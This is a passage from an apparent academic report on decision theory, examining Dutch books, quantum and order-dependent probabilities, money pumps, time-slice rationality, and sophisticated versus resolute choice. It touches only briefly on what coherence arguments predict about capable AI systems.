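Some of their other examples don't work. They suggest it could be rational to judge "a Samsung phone explodes and Apple's shares rise" more likely than "Apple's shares rise", because the explosion makes Apple a different competitor. But Apple's shares have one market price, and a bet on a rise pays out whether or not a phone has exploded. A bookmaker could therefore exploit this judgment in the same way as the one about hair and eyes.

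### The same beliefs, safe and unsafe

Whether an agent's beliefs are exploitable can depend on how bets pay out. In an example adapted from *Dutch Books and nonclassical probability spaces* (Wroński and Godziszewski, 2016), an agent gives a six-sided die a probability of 3/4 of landing on an odd number, 1/4 of landing on an even number, and 1/2 of landing in any other set of three faces. Each question looks fine on its own because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" always add up to 1.

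But no set of probabilities for the six faces fits all these beliefs. The agent considers {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} equally likely, so 1 and 3 must be equally likely. Similar comparisons show that each odd face must have a probability of 1/4 and each even face 1/12. The group {1, 2, 4} would then have a probability of 5/12, but the agent gives it 1/2.

If one roll decides every bet, four bets are enough to exploit the agent. It sells $1 bets on {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} for 50 cents each and buys a $1 bet on an odd number for 75 cents, which leaves it 75 cents ahead before the roll. If the roll is odd, it pays out on two bets and wins one. If the roll is even, it pays out on one bet and wins nothing. Either way, it pays out a net $1 and loses 25 cents overall. Wroński and Godziszewski prove that, for any finite set of possible results, an agent is open to a Dutch book of this type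 exactly when no ordinary probabilities fit its beliefs.

Suppose that each question needs its own test, and that carrying out one test makes the others impossible. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky proposed a betting rule for such cases, in which the bookmaker chooses one test and refunds the bets on all the others. Under this rule, the agent with the strange beliefs about the die is safe from a Dutch book. A Dutch book would have to guarantee a loss whichever test the bookmaker chose, using only the bets on that test. This is impossible because the agent's probabilities for any one test are ordinary.

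### Bets on quantum objects

Some measurements of quantum particles exclude one another in this way. In *Betting on Quantum Objects*, Steeger (2017) shows that the probabilities of quantum theory avoid Dutch books when each set of bets covers only results that someone could test together. Steeger then considers bets on a particle before anyone measures it. No person could check the answers, so Steeger imagines a bookmaker who knows the particle's exact state.

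On one view of quantum objects, a statement about a particle can be partly true, and a bet on it pays in proportion. If the particle's state is an arrow at 0°, a $1 bet on the answer at 30° pays cos²30°, or 75 cents. Steeger proves that, under this rule, an agent with a probability for every such statement avoids Dutch books if and only if its probabilities come from a belief operator, as they do in the theorem of Danilov and colleagues. (The proof covers spaces with a finite number of dimensions.)

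This is because these probabilities are averages of what the bets could pay. If every price is such an average, with the same weights on the particle's possible states, the agent's average result is zero, so it can't lose in every state. Otherwise, a geometric theorem guarantees that some combination of bets loses in every state.

The theorem depends on the payout rule. If the bookmaker instead pays 50 cents on every statement that is neither definitely true nor definitely false, an agent certain that the arrow lies at 0° will still pay $1 for a bet on 0° and 75 cents for a bet on 30°, a total of $1.75. If the arrow is at either angle, one bet pays $1 and the other 50 cents. At any other angle, the two bets pay at most $1 in total. The agent therefore always loses at least 25 cents. Steeger proves that a fixed payment of any amount also makes quantum probabilities exploitable for a pair of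 entangled electrons.

An agent could escape any of these losses by refusing to bet, but faulty probabilities would still make its estimates less accurate than they could be. Steeger (2019), in *Probabilism for stochastic theories*, proves that if the true chances come from a quantum state, an agent's estimates have the form quantum theory requires if and only if no rival set of estimates is sure to be more accurate. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) argues that an agent that believes a system is quantum must use quantum probabilities, because ordinary ones would leave it open to a Dutch book.

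There is less agreement about what a Dutch book proves when it depends on forcing incompatible measurements into a single set of possibilities. Steeger and Teh (2017), in *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations*, show that the more strongly the results resist a single context-free description, the stronger the Dutch book. But they think it is controversial to call the beliefs irrational on that basis, because the bets may assume that a particle has definite values that quantum theory doesn't give it.

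### Which order-dependent beliefs are safe

An agent with order-dependent beliefs is safe from Dutch books if its probabilities obey the ordinary rules within each order of questions and no single fact decides bets that the agent has priced in different orders.

Some of an agent's beliefs about its own reactions can meet both conditions. If thinking about its roof really changes how much the agent would enjoy a quiet job, its predictions with and without that thought are about different events, so they can safely differ. But if it would enjoy the job equally either way, changing its prediction is as much of a mistake as the one about hair and eyes.

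An agent whose beliefs about a coin in a closed box, a share price or Linda's job depend on the order of the questions can be made to take a guaranteed loss, because the order doesn't change the facts. A bookmaker can ask for the agent's price in each order, then buy the bet from the agent at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. Calling the questions incompatible doesn't prevent the loss, because the bookmaker can still settle both bets on the same result.

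The coherence argument remains fairly strong for beliefs like these. An agent that bets on outside facts has a reason to make its probabilities independent of order, and people can do this to some extent. Pothos and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which brief training in the algebra of sets made the conjunction fallacy less common. But consistency can require a lot of memory. To treat ten yes/no questions as compatible, an agent may need a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers, whereas the simplest quantum model represents all ten questions in a two-dimensional space. As with choices from lists, limited memory can be a reason to accept some order dependence, at least for an agent that rarely meets anyone who would exploit it.

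## Money pumps against order-dependent agents, premise by premise

Unlike Dutch books, which exploit an agent's probabilities, money pumps exploit its preferences. An agent whose preferences depend on order seems easy to exploit, because a trader can sell it something after one question and buy it back after another. Three examples show how this might work. Danilov and colleagues describe one, a smartphone sale. The other two, about hot drinks and a bet, are new to this report.

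### Drinks, a bet and a smartphone

An agent values tea and coffee equally, at 5 each, except that it adds 1 to the value of whichever it considered last. A unit of money is worth 1 to it. The agent is holding a cup of tea when a trader describes coffee. Coffee is now worth 6 and tea 5, so the agent pays 0.5 to swap. The trader then describes tea, which makes tea worth 6 and coffee 5, and the agent pays another 0.5 to swap back. It has its tea again but has lost 1 unit of money, and the trader can repeat both trades.

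This agent has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, and each trade leaves it 0.5 better off by its ranking at the time. Yet after both trades it would rather have refused them, whichever drink it considered last, because it has the same tea and 1 less to spend. After only the first trade, it has coffee and 0.5 less money, which is better than its starting position if it considered coffee last and worse if it considered tea last.

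The second pump uses the bet whose value halves when someone asks an incompatible question. The agent begins certain that the bet will pay 1, and buys it from a trader for 0.99. The trader then asks the question whose answers lie at 45° and −45°. Whichever answer the agent gives, the bet is now worth 0.5 to it, so it sells the bet back for 0.51. It has lost 0.48, although by its own valuation it gained 0.01 on each trade, because the bet's value to it fell by 0.5 when it answered the question between the trades. The trader took no risk, because it bought back the only bet it sold.

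The cycle can restart with a new bet. If the agent gave the answer at 45°, it is certain that it would give the same answer again, so the trader sells it a bet on that answer for 0.99. Before anyone repeats the question, the trader asks the original one, whose answers lie at 0° and 90°. Both are 45° from the arrow, so the new bet's value also falls to 0.5, and the trader buys it back for 0.51. The agent has now lost 0.96 and is certain of its latest answer, so the trader can offer it a third bet. The same method works if the agent first gave the answer at −45°.

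In an example from Danilov and colleagues, a customer is considering a smartphone that costs $300. She thinks it has a 1/4 probability of being excellent, which would be worth 600 to her, and a 3/4 probability of being standard, which would be worth 100. Its expected utility is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225. Keeping her money is worth 300, so she doesn't buy. The seller then talks about famous people who use the phone. She asks whether Beyoncé has one, and the seller truthfully answers yes or no. In the model, the phone's glamour and its usefulness to her are incompatible questions, with directions 45° apart, so after either answer she considers "excellent" and "standard" equally likely. The phone is now worth 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 100 = 350 to her (the paper misprints this as 400), and she buys it.

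This isn't yet a money pump, because although she overpaid by 75 by her first valuation, she gained 50 by her second. To complete a pump, the seller would have to lower her valuation again and buy the phone back cheaply. No single question is sure to do this. On the flat page, the probabilities of "excellent" after the two answers to a question always add up to 1, so at least one answer leaves the phone worth 350 or more. But Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky proved that a long enough series of questions could almost certainly do it.

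### Pumps that hold preferences fixed

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with pumps that work differently. He requires a pump to make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. The trader may not rely on anything the agent doesn't know, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout.

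The three-penny cycle fails this standard because an agent that knew all the offers in advance would see that some of the trades were against its interests and would stop partway. Gustafsson therefore uses a version in which looking ahead leads the agent into the loss. The agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is offered A− (A minus a small payment), then B, then C, and accepting any offer ends the series.

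The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, so it takes A−, which it prefers to B. It has paid for A when it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost the agent over a million dollars.

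Gustafsson's pump for completeness uses none of the other axioms. His pump for transitivity assumes completeness, and his pump for independence assumes both. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

An agent with cyclic preferences has all of them at once, so it has no ranking at any time. The agent in the drinks example always has a ranking, because it prefers coffee to tea at one moment and tea to coffee at another, but never both at once, since a strict preference cannot run in both directions. A test at any single moment would find no violation to which Gustafsson's argument applies. Gustafsson also says that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences. He argues only that agents cannot defend cyclic preferences by giving them up when a trader appears.

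A pump that works through changing preferences needs several premises of its own:

1. The trader controls the order in which the agent considers things.
2. Money, or whatever the agent pays with, keeps its value throughout.
3. The agent acts on whatever it prefers at the moment.
4. It does not foresee that its preferences will change.
5. The agent before the change and the agent after it are the same party, so one must answer for what the other does.

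### Who controls the order

The agent with the drinks can lose money without anyone trying to exploit it. Suppose it can pay 0.5 once a day to swap drinks, and chance determines which drink it thinks of last. Half the time, it thinks last of the drink it doesn't have and pays to swap, so it loses 0.25 a day on average.

The bet requires a much more active trader. In a market with a fixed price of 0.75, the agent would buy the bet while it was certain of winning and sell it after the incompatible question, getting back what it paid, minus any fees. To take 0.48 from the agent, a trader must know the agent's belief state and change the price when the agent's opinion changes. On the flat page, the agent reveals its belief state with its first answer.

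The phone seller changes only the subject of conversation, never the price. Danilov and colleagues connect this to the work of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who argue that markets systematically exploit people who can be manipulated. On this view, the argument need not assume a trader with unusual powers, because sellers look for profitable topics just as they look for profitable products. But a customer in a competitive market will also hear from rival sellers, who have reasons to change the subject again, so no one seller controls the whole order of topics.

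### Whether money keeps its value

Gustafsson points out that an agent that doesn't care about having more money isn't irrational to lose it. For a money pump to show irrationality, the agent has to lose something it does care about, but this need not be money. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives the example of someone who keeps changing their mind about which apartment to rent. Each time, they might have to make the effort of going back to the rental agency, or be embarrassed to admit that they have changed their mind again.

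If preferences are fixed, the money pump only requires the agent to prefer A to a slightly worse version of A. If preferences depend on order, the agent must have that preference in every order. Suppose that thinking about coffee made the agent prefer to have less money. Tea with 1 less to spend would then be better than tea by one of its rankings and worse by the other. The round trip would no longer be a dominated strategy, because it would leave the agent worse off by only one of those rankings.

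The bet and the phone avoid this problem because the questions leave the agent's utility function unchanged. For other agents, this is an empirical assumption. It is fairly safe for things like money and time, which are useful for many purposes, but less so for something the agent wants for its own sake. *A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion, raises the more radical possibility that an agent that pays to go round a cycle forever may simply like that kind of history, in which case it is getting what it wants.

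Even an agent that always values money might not pay forever. As it gets poorer, each dollar may become more valuable to it, until the fee for a swap is worth more than the extra 1 it adds to the drink it considered last. It will then stop swapping unless the trader reduces the fee. Gustafsson thinks the size of the loss doesn't matter, because paying anything for what one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality. That is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but the coherence argument also predicts what capable AI systems will become, and a system that loses only a few pennies to its preferences has little reason to change them.

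### Acting on present preferences without foresight

Gustafsson distinguishes two ways an agent can follow its present preferences. A myopic agent treats each decision as the only one it will make. A naive agent chooses the plan that now looks best, without considering whether it will later abandon that plan. Both lose money in the drinks pump. After the naive agent hears about coffee, its best plan is to swap once and keep the coffee, which it values at 5.5 after the fee. It swaps, intending to stop there, but then hears about tea and adopts a new plan.

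Foresight would prevent both this pump and the one with the bet. An agent that expected to swap back would refuse the first swap, since it would rather keep its tea than end up with tea and 1 less. An agent that expected the 45° question would value the bet at 0.5 from the start and wouldn't pay 0.99 for it.

Both pumps are weak evidence of irrationality. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent, but here the trader knows which question is coming and the agent doesn't. Gustafsson mentions a different condition, proposed by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which allows the trader to know more as long as it behaves as the agent expects. The pumps fail this condition too, because an agent that expected the trader's next move would not have made the first trade.

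Not knowing how it will choose later excuses an agent's first loss more than its hundredth. By then, the agent with the drinks has plenty of evidence about what it does after someone mentions tea. It can keep losing money only if it keeps no record of its trades or fails to learn from them, which is an additional fault. The agent with the bet also has plenty of evidence, since it loses 0.48 every round.

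But foresight does not protect an order-dependent agent from every sure loss. Suppose a machine will dispense tea or coffee, with a 50% chance of each. After considering coffee, the agent can pay 0.2 to raise the chance of coffee by 50 percentage points. Later, after considering tea, it can pay 0.2 to raise the chance of tea by 50 points. The table shows how the agent values each result at the two times.

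| Payments | Chance of coffee | Value with coffee considered last | Value with tea considered last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Only the earlier one | 100% | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Only the later one | 0% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Both | 50% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

When the agent has just considered coffee, paying leaves it 0.3 better off whether or not it will pay again later (5.8 instead of 5.5, or 5.1 instead of 4.8). When it has just considered tea, paying again leaves it 0.3 better off whatever it did before. So it pays both times, the chances return to 50%, and it ends up 0.4 worse off according to either ranking. The agent could have known everything in advance, and the owner of the machine needs no secret information. The example meets Gustafsson's standard in every respect except that the agent's preferences change. Whether the loss shows that the agent is irrational therefore depends on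 whether an agent is accountable for what it does at other times.

### Disagreement between people and within one person

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen argued that a sure loss from bets made at different times doesn't show that anyone is irrational. Easwaran and Stern recount his main example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. A bookmaker bets $1 against Christensen's $3 that it will rain, then bets $2 against his wife's $2 that it won't. Each spouse considers their own bet fair. If it rains, the bookmaker collects $3 from him and pays her $2. If it doesn't, the bookmaker pays him $1 and collects $2 from her, so the couple loses $1 either way.

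Christensen thinks a married couple is obviously free to disagree about the weather. If a sure loss doesn't show that the couple should agree, it doesn't show that one person should have the same opinion at two different times.

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* turns this comparison into a general theory. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden proposes that what someone ought to believe now does not depend directly on what they believed before, and that past attitudes matter only through the traces they leave, such as memories. He also proposes that people should treat their own past and future beliefs as they treat other people's.

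Hedden applies this to an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a statement E, and a probability of 0.75 to a statement H given E. If it learns that E is true, it will assign H a probability of only 0.65, which violates Bayes' rule. A bookmaker first offers it two bets. One wins $25 if E and H are both true, loses $75 if E is true and H is false, and is void if E is false. The other wins $5 if E is true and loses $5 if E is false. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker offers a third bet, which loses $35 if H is true and wins $65 if H is false.

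Every bet has an expected value of zero when the bookmaker offers it, so an extra cent is enough to persuade the agent to accept. If E is false, the agent loses $5 on the second bet. If E and H are both true, it wins $25 and $5 but loses $35. If E is true and H is false, it loses $75 but wins $5 and $65. In every case its net loss is $5, minus the extra cent or two.

Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. The agent's earlier self prefers to accept its bets whatever the later self does, and the later self prefers to accept its own bet whatever the earlier self did. Each wishes the other would refuse. The drinks machine case has the same structure. People generally accept that both prisoners can be rational, and Hedden thinks the same is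 true of the earlier and later selves.

A person can also have good judgment now and still be exploitable in the future. Hedden describes someone who expects to get drunk tonight and overestimate their ability to drive. They are right not to adopt that opinion in advance, even though a bookmaker could profit from the change in their opinion. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a test of whether a sure loss counts as incoherence, and the Dutch book for always deferring to one's future beliefs fails it.

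Gustafsson answers the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma by arguing that the dilemma depends on two players who want different things, while all the agent's time-slices in his pumps have the same preferences. The later time-slices also know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This is a good defence of his own pumps, but it doesn't help against an order-dependent agent, because that agent's time-slices do want different things.

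*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement of rationality as irreducibly about time if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single moment. The agent with the drinks satisfies the axioms at every moment, so if it is irrational, it must be violating such a requirement. Hedden holds that there are none. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to reject the assumption, made by some theories of idealized agents, that rational agents must be consistent over time.

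### Why beliefs are easier to criticize than tastes

Hedden's theory can still fault someone who keeps changing his mind. One of his examples is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden agrees that something is wrong with Frank, but he finds the fault in what Frank believes at particular times rather than in the change between them. Hedden prefers the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch, so if his beliefs differ, the evidence fails to support them at one of those times at least.

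The same reasoning applies to a bet on the coin in the closed box. The agent's probability for heads is 1 before an unrelated question and 1/2 after it. The question gives the agent no new evidence about the coin, so at least one of these probabilities must be irrational by itself, and the agent loses 0.48 as a result. So although Hedden rejects the argument from sure losses, Hedden's view does not excuse order-dependent beliefs about outside facts.

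Many philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one opinion, as when jurors disagree after a difficult trial. Hedden offers them a weaker version of his view, on which people may change their beliefs without new evidence but shouldn't plan or be disposed to do so. Even this version would count against an agent that reliably changes its probabilities whenever someone asks the right question.

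No such argument applies to the drinks, because evidence doesn't determine how much an agent should enjoy tea. Hedden's paper deals only with beliefs. If an agent's tastes depend on order, a critic has to show that the agent is responsible for its choices as a sequence.

### Responsibility for the whole sequence

Some philosophers accept Christensen's comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. Darrell Rowbottom replied that it can't be rational for a couple to go on losing their joint savings to a bookmaker when they could easily talk to each other first. Easwaran and Stern take the middle position that a group of people, or the time-slices of one person, should be coherent when they share a goal and can coordinate.

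They imagine a couple shopping for dinner. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys ingredients for a roast. The couple have made a mistake, because they want a pleasant meal together and could have discussed it. But two mathematicians with the same goal, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad in 1965, aren't irrational if the Cold War prevents them from combining what they know. Two members of opposing political parties whose actions together harm one of the parties aren't irrational either, since they don't share a goal. A person's earlier and later selves can also lack a shared goal. When Saul changed his values on the road to Damascus, he could reasonably have come to see his earlier self as a competitor.

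By this standard, the agent with the drinks has little excuse, because both of its rankings favour having more money and it presumably remembers what it has just done. But it can avoid the loss just by refusing to pay to undo its own choices, without settling whether tea is better than coffee.

Easwaran and Stern give a reason to think this may not always be enough. When they discuss beliefs, they argue that the members of a group don't know what options they will face, so the members have to agree on how much they would risk for a given gain, rather than just on a plan. That amounts to having the same probabilities. Similarly, an agent that can't predict which trades it will be offered may need a fixed rate of exchange between tea, coffee and money, which would in effect be a single ranking.

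The agent with the bet has more trouble coordinating. On the flat page, its belief state after an answer depends only on that answer, so it retains nothing of what it believed before. Easwaran and Stern say that time-slices with limited communication should be as coherent as they can be. An agent that wrote down its earlier opinions could therefore do better than one that relied only on its belief state.

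A related reply is that acting over time requires plans. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* describes a student called Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. She never finishes a degree, although nobody has exploited her. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement must apply over time, which is to fill in the details of one's incomplete plans. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements on mental processes that take time, such as reasoning. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* lists unstable wants, scarce opportunities and limited time to think among the things that agents have to manage. On this view, an agent that makes plans can't excuse a bad sequence of actions by showing that each one seemed right at the time.

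Thoma asks what gives an agent a reason to be consistent in this way. She argues that we should judge choices by an agent's basic desires instead of its preferences between whole options, because those preferences can misrepresent the desires behind them. If the agent with the drinks only wants something warm, and tea and coffee are equally warm, none of its desires supports paying to swap. Paying is then an ordinary mistake that more careful thought could correct. If the agent's desires really do change with the order, it isn't making that mistake.

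Even then, the agent wants money, so it has a reason not to give it to a trader for nothing. But Thoma points out that agents can avoid a pump without permanently changing their preferences, by acting against a preference at the crucial moment or adjusting it for a while. She concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory apply only to agents that want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. An order-dependent agent without that desire has a reason to refuse some trades, but no reason to settle on one ranking.

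## Planning ahead, sophisticated choice and resolute choice

An agent whose preferences change with the order of questions can often avoid a money pump by considering its later choices before it makes the first one. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of acting over time. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now and ignores that its preferences may change. A sophisticated agent predicts its later preferences and plans around them. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even if it would later rather do something else. The three types of agent differ in how much they lose and in how much of their order dependence they keep.

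### The same trades, three agents

A decision tree is a diagram of a series of choices. It branches at decision nodes, where the agent picks a move, and at chance nodes, where an event with known probabilities determines what comes next. Each path ends in a consequence. A plan specifies a move for every decision node the agent might reach. The economist Peter Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, points out that the part of a tree that follows a node is itself a decision tree, and that an agent can make a new plan at each decision node it reaches. So only the first move of a plan is certain to be carried out.

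The trades at 0.99 and 0.51 form a small decision tree. The agent can decline the bet or buy it for 0.99. If it buys, the trader asks the 45° question, and the agent can then sell the bet back for 0.51 or keep it. If the bet is on the coin in the closed box, keeping it is still worth 1 by the agent's initial beliefs. That value falls to 0.5 if the question actually changes the outcome, as it might for a bet on the agent's own reactions.

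| Plan | Value if the question doesn't affect the outcome | Value if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and keep | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Buy and sell back | −0.48 | −0.48 |

The naive agent buys the bet and intends to keep it, but after the question it abandons its plan and sells, losing 0.48.

The sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means working out its last choice first. It predicts that after the question it will prefer 0.51 to the bet. Buying would therefore leave it 0.48 worse off, so it declines.

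The resolute agent compares the three plans using its initial beliefs and sticks to the best one. If the bet is on the coin, it buys the bet and refuses the later offer, because it initially expects this plan to earn 0.01. If the question would change the outcome, it declines the bet, as the sophisticated agent does.

### Paying not to be asked

Declining to buy costs the sophisticated agent almost nothing. But suppose it already owns the bet, and someone is about to ask it the 45° question and then offer 0.51 for it. The agent expects to sell, so being asked would leave it with 0.51 instead of a bet it considers certain to pay 1. It will pay up to 0.49 to avoid the question. If avoiding the question costs 0.40, the agent pays and expects to end up with 0.60.

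An agent that updates by Bayes' rule would not do this, at least when nobody else reacts to what it learns. Learning an answer can't lower its valuations on average, and the agent could always act as it would have without the answer.

Whether the sophisticated agent's payment is a real loss depends on what the bet is about. If the question would change the outcome, answering it and keeping the bet is worth 0.5, while selling the bet brings 0.51. Paying 0.40 for silence leaves the agent 0.09 better off than selling, so the payment is worthwhile. If the bet is on the coin, answering and keeping the bet would have been worth 1 by the agent's own present beliefs, so the agent has spent 0.40 to protect itself from its own later mistake.

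This resembles the pump that Gustafsson uses against cyclic preferences, in which an agent with foresight pays at the start because it can't rely on itself to refuse later offers. The trader needs no secret information and can return with another threat. Foresight therefore protects the agent from the original trades but exposes it to a form of extortion. The resolute agent is immune in the coin case. It answers the question, keeps the bet, and gives up only the 0.01 that it would then prefer to take.

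### Hammond's argument that only the future counts

The sophisticated agent makes each choice by looking only at what lies ahead. Hammond argued that an agent that does this consistently, in every possible decision tree, must maximize expected utility. His theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond, 1988) is about rules that specify the acceptable moves at each decision node, and it starts from three premises.

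1. Consequentialism. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
2. Consistency. The acceptable moves at a node are the same as they would be if the tree began there.
3. Unrestricted domain. The rule covers every possible finite tree.

Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. In the first tree, a chance node leads to Z with probability 1−p and to a choice between X and Y with probability p. By consistency, the agent picks X if it gets the choice, so it ends up with the lottery pX + (1−p)Z. In the second tree, the agent chooses immediately between pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z. The same lotteries are achievable in both trees, so by consequentialism it must pick pX + (1−p)Z in the second tree too, as independence requires. Someone with the usual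 preferences in the Allais paradox can't satisfy both premises, because before the coin toss they want the 90% chance of $5 million, and after it they want the certain million.

A similar argument rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pick A if offered all three at once. Suppose it then faces a tree in which it can either take B immediately or move on to a choice between A and C. Consequentialism requires it to end with A, but by consistency it takes C at the second choice, since it prefers C to A. If it would have picked B or C from the three, a rearranged tree produces the same contradiction.

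If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximize expected utility. In a later paper, Hammond derives the same axioms from the idea that behaviour should avoid predictably regrettable consequences, meaning those that result from mistakes the agent could have recognized in advance rather than from bad luck. One of his examples, taken from Savage, is a man tempted to add a $93.85 radio to the new car he is buying, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

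Completeness is easier to derive than the other axioms. The rule must always permit at least one move, so for any pair of options, the agent counts as preferring one or being indifferent. Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." Arrow's claim is true of behaviour, but an agent that picks the egg over the album may still have a preferential gap between them.

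The argument for consistency is weaker than the mathematics. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects that agents who don't maximize expected utility risk abandoning their plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. This fairly describes the naive agent, but an agent can also avoid the problem by keeping to its plans, which violates the second premise.

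An order-dependent agent violates the second premise. It swaps tea for coffee if it has just considered coffee but not if it has just considered tea, even though the choices ahead are the same. Hammond's theorem shows that such an agent can't satisfy all the premises, but it gives the agent no reason to ignore which questions it has already answered.

### Machina and McClennen

Hammond names two critics who he thinks did understand the theory, the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen. Both reject the idea that only the future counts.

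Machina argued that risks an agent has already run can still matter. Gustafsson recounts his example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. This violates independence, since mixing two options that she ranks equally produces something she likes better. The coin lands heads, so the treat goes to Abigail. If the mother considered only what lay ahead, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss the coin again. She doesn't, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

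Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once we describe them separately, her choice depends only on the outcomes that are still possible. This reply is convincing for the mother, but less so for someone with the Allais preferences who doesn't care about a gamble's history for its own sake and ranks whole lotteries in a way that no utility function captures.

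Machina's reply helps an order-dependent agent less than it seems. His agent has one ranking of complete lotteries and uses it for every choice, taking into account the branches that didn't happen. For an order-dependent agent, an earlier question about famous people's phones changes the ranking itself and isn't a risk the agent has run.

McClennen proposed resolute choice as a general alternative. He rejected separability, the condition that an agent must choose at each node as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem. Separability plays the same role as Hammond's consistency premise, and Gustafsson relies on a version of it in his money pumps. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". It describes sophisticated choice as the non-cooperative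 solution, in which each self does the best it can given what the others will do.

The drinks machine is the clearest case for cooperation. Sophisticated selves each pay and end up with 5.1, but if they agreed not to pay, each would get 5.5. Foresight can't produce this result while each self remains free to pay on its turn.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* accepts that a resolute agent can depart from expected utility without following a dominated strategy. It identifies psychological feasibility as the main difficulty, because a promise to oneself may not be credible, whereas the non-cooperative solution is. It also notes that any cooperation between selves invalidates the usual shortcut of solving a decision tree's last choices first and working backwards. A resolute agent may instead have to compare whole plans, and their number grows very quickly with the size of the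 tree.

### Gustafsson against resolute choice

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops seeming plausible once someone explains how it works. In his pump for cyclic preferences, the agent holds A and receives offers of A−, B and C in turn. A resolute agent plans to refuse them all. When the offer of C arrives, it still prefers C to A, so something has to stop it from accepting. Gustafsson examines six proposals for what that could be.

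On the simplest proposal, when the last offer lets the agent choose between A and C, it refuses C even though it prefers C. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The plan was a good way of avoiding a loss when the agent adopted it, but by the last offer there is no longer any loss to avoid.

One possible reply to the money pump is that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers A to C. Gustafsson answers that if an agent must give up its preferences to escape exploitation, those preferences were faulty, so the money-pump argument still succeeds. He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option missing from the original tree. If we include it with a large enough penalty, the agent will decline it and the pump will work again. He raises the same difficulty for the suggestion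 that an agent can't depart from a plan it has adopted, because binding oneself to a plan is also an extra option. Odysseus needed ropes to stay on his ship, and he could have chosen to sail past the Sirens without them.

On two more proposals, the agent cares about keeping to its plans. One treats this as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about its other preferences, and Gustafsson replies that it belongs with everything else the agent cares about. The other includes it in the description of the outcomes, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have lapsed, just as it is to finish a bad meal because one has paid for it. On the last proposal, the agent keeps to its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. This never requires the agent to act against a preference, but here the agent prefers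 C, so it would still depart from its plan.

Thornley has given the best short reply on behalf of AI designers. They need to know only whether an artificial agent can keep to a plan, which it obviously can, so it matters little to them whether doing so is irrational. This also answers the coherence argument, which predicts that capable systems will stop following dominated strategies. A system can avoid those strategies by keeping to a plan, even if some philosophers consider that irrational. Gustafsson's question remains, though, because a system that regularly acts against its present preferences may have some tendency to stop doing so.

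Another reply comes from the study of temptation, as when someone on a diet sees a cake. Thoma argues that if preferences are the final standard, a preference formed under temptation has as much authority as any other, so only an appeal to more basic desires can justify resisting it. This argument suits the coin bet very well, because after an unrelated question, the agent's low valuation of the bet is a poor guide to how much money the bet will bring, and the agent should ignore that valuation. The reply doesn't work if the question has changed the agent's basic desires.

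The argument about the extra resources that planning takes proves less about machines than about rationality in general. Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which a plan that takes many resources could lead to exploitation, but an agent that can store a plan using almost no resources will seldom meet that situation. His objection to changing one's preferences is the hardest to answer, because he doesn't deny that resolute agents escape exploitation but says that they concede the argument by doing so.

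### Rules for agents with preferential gaps

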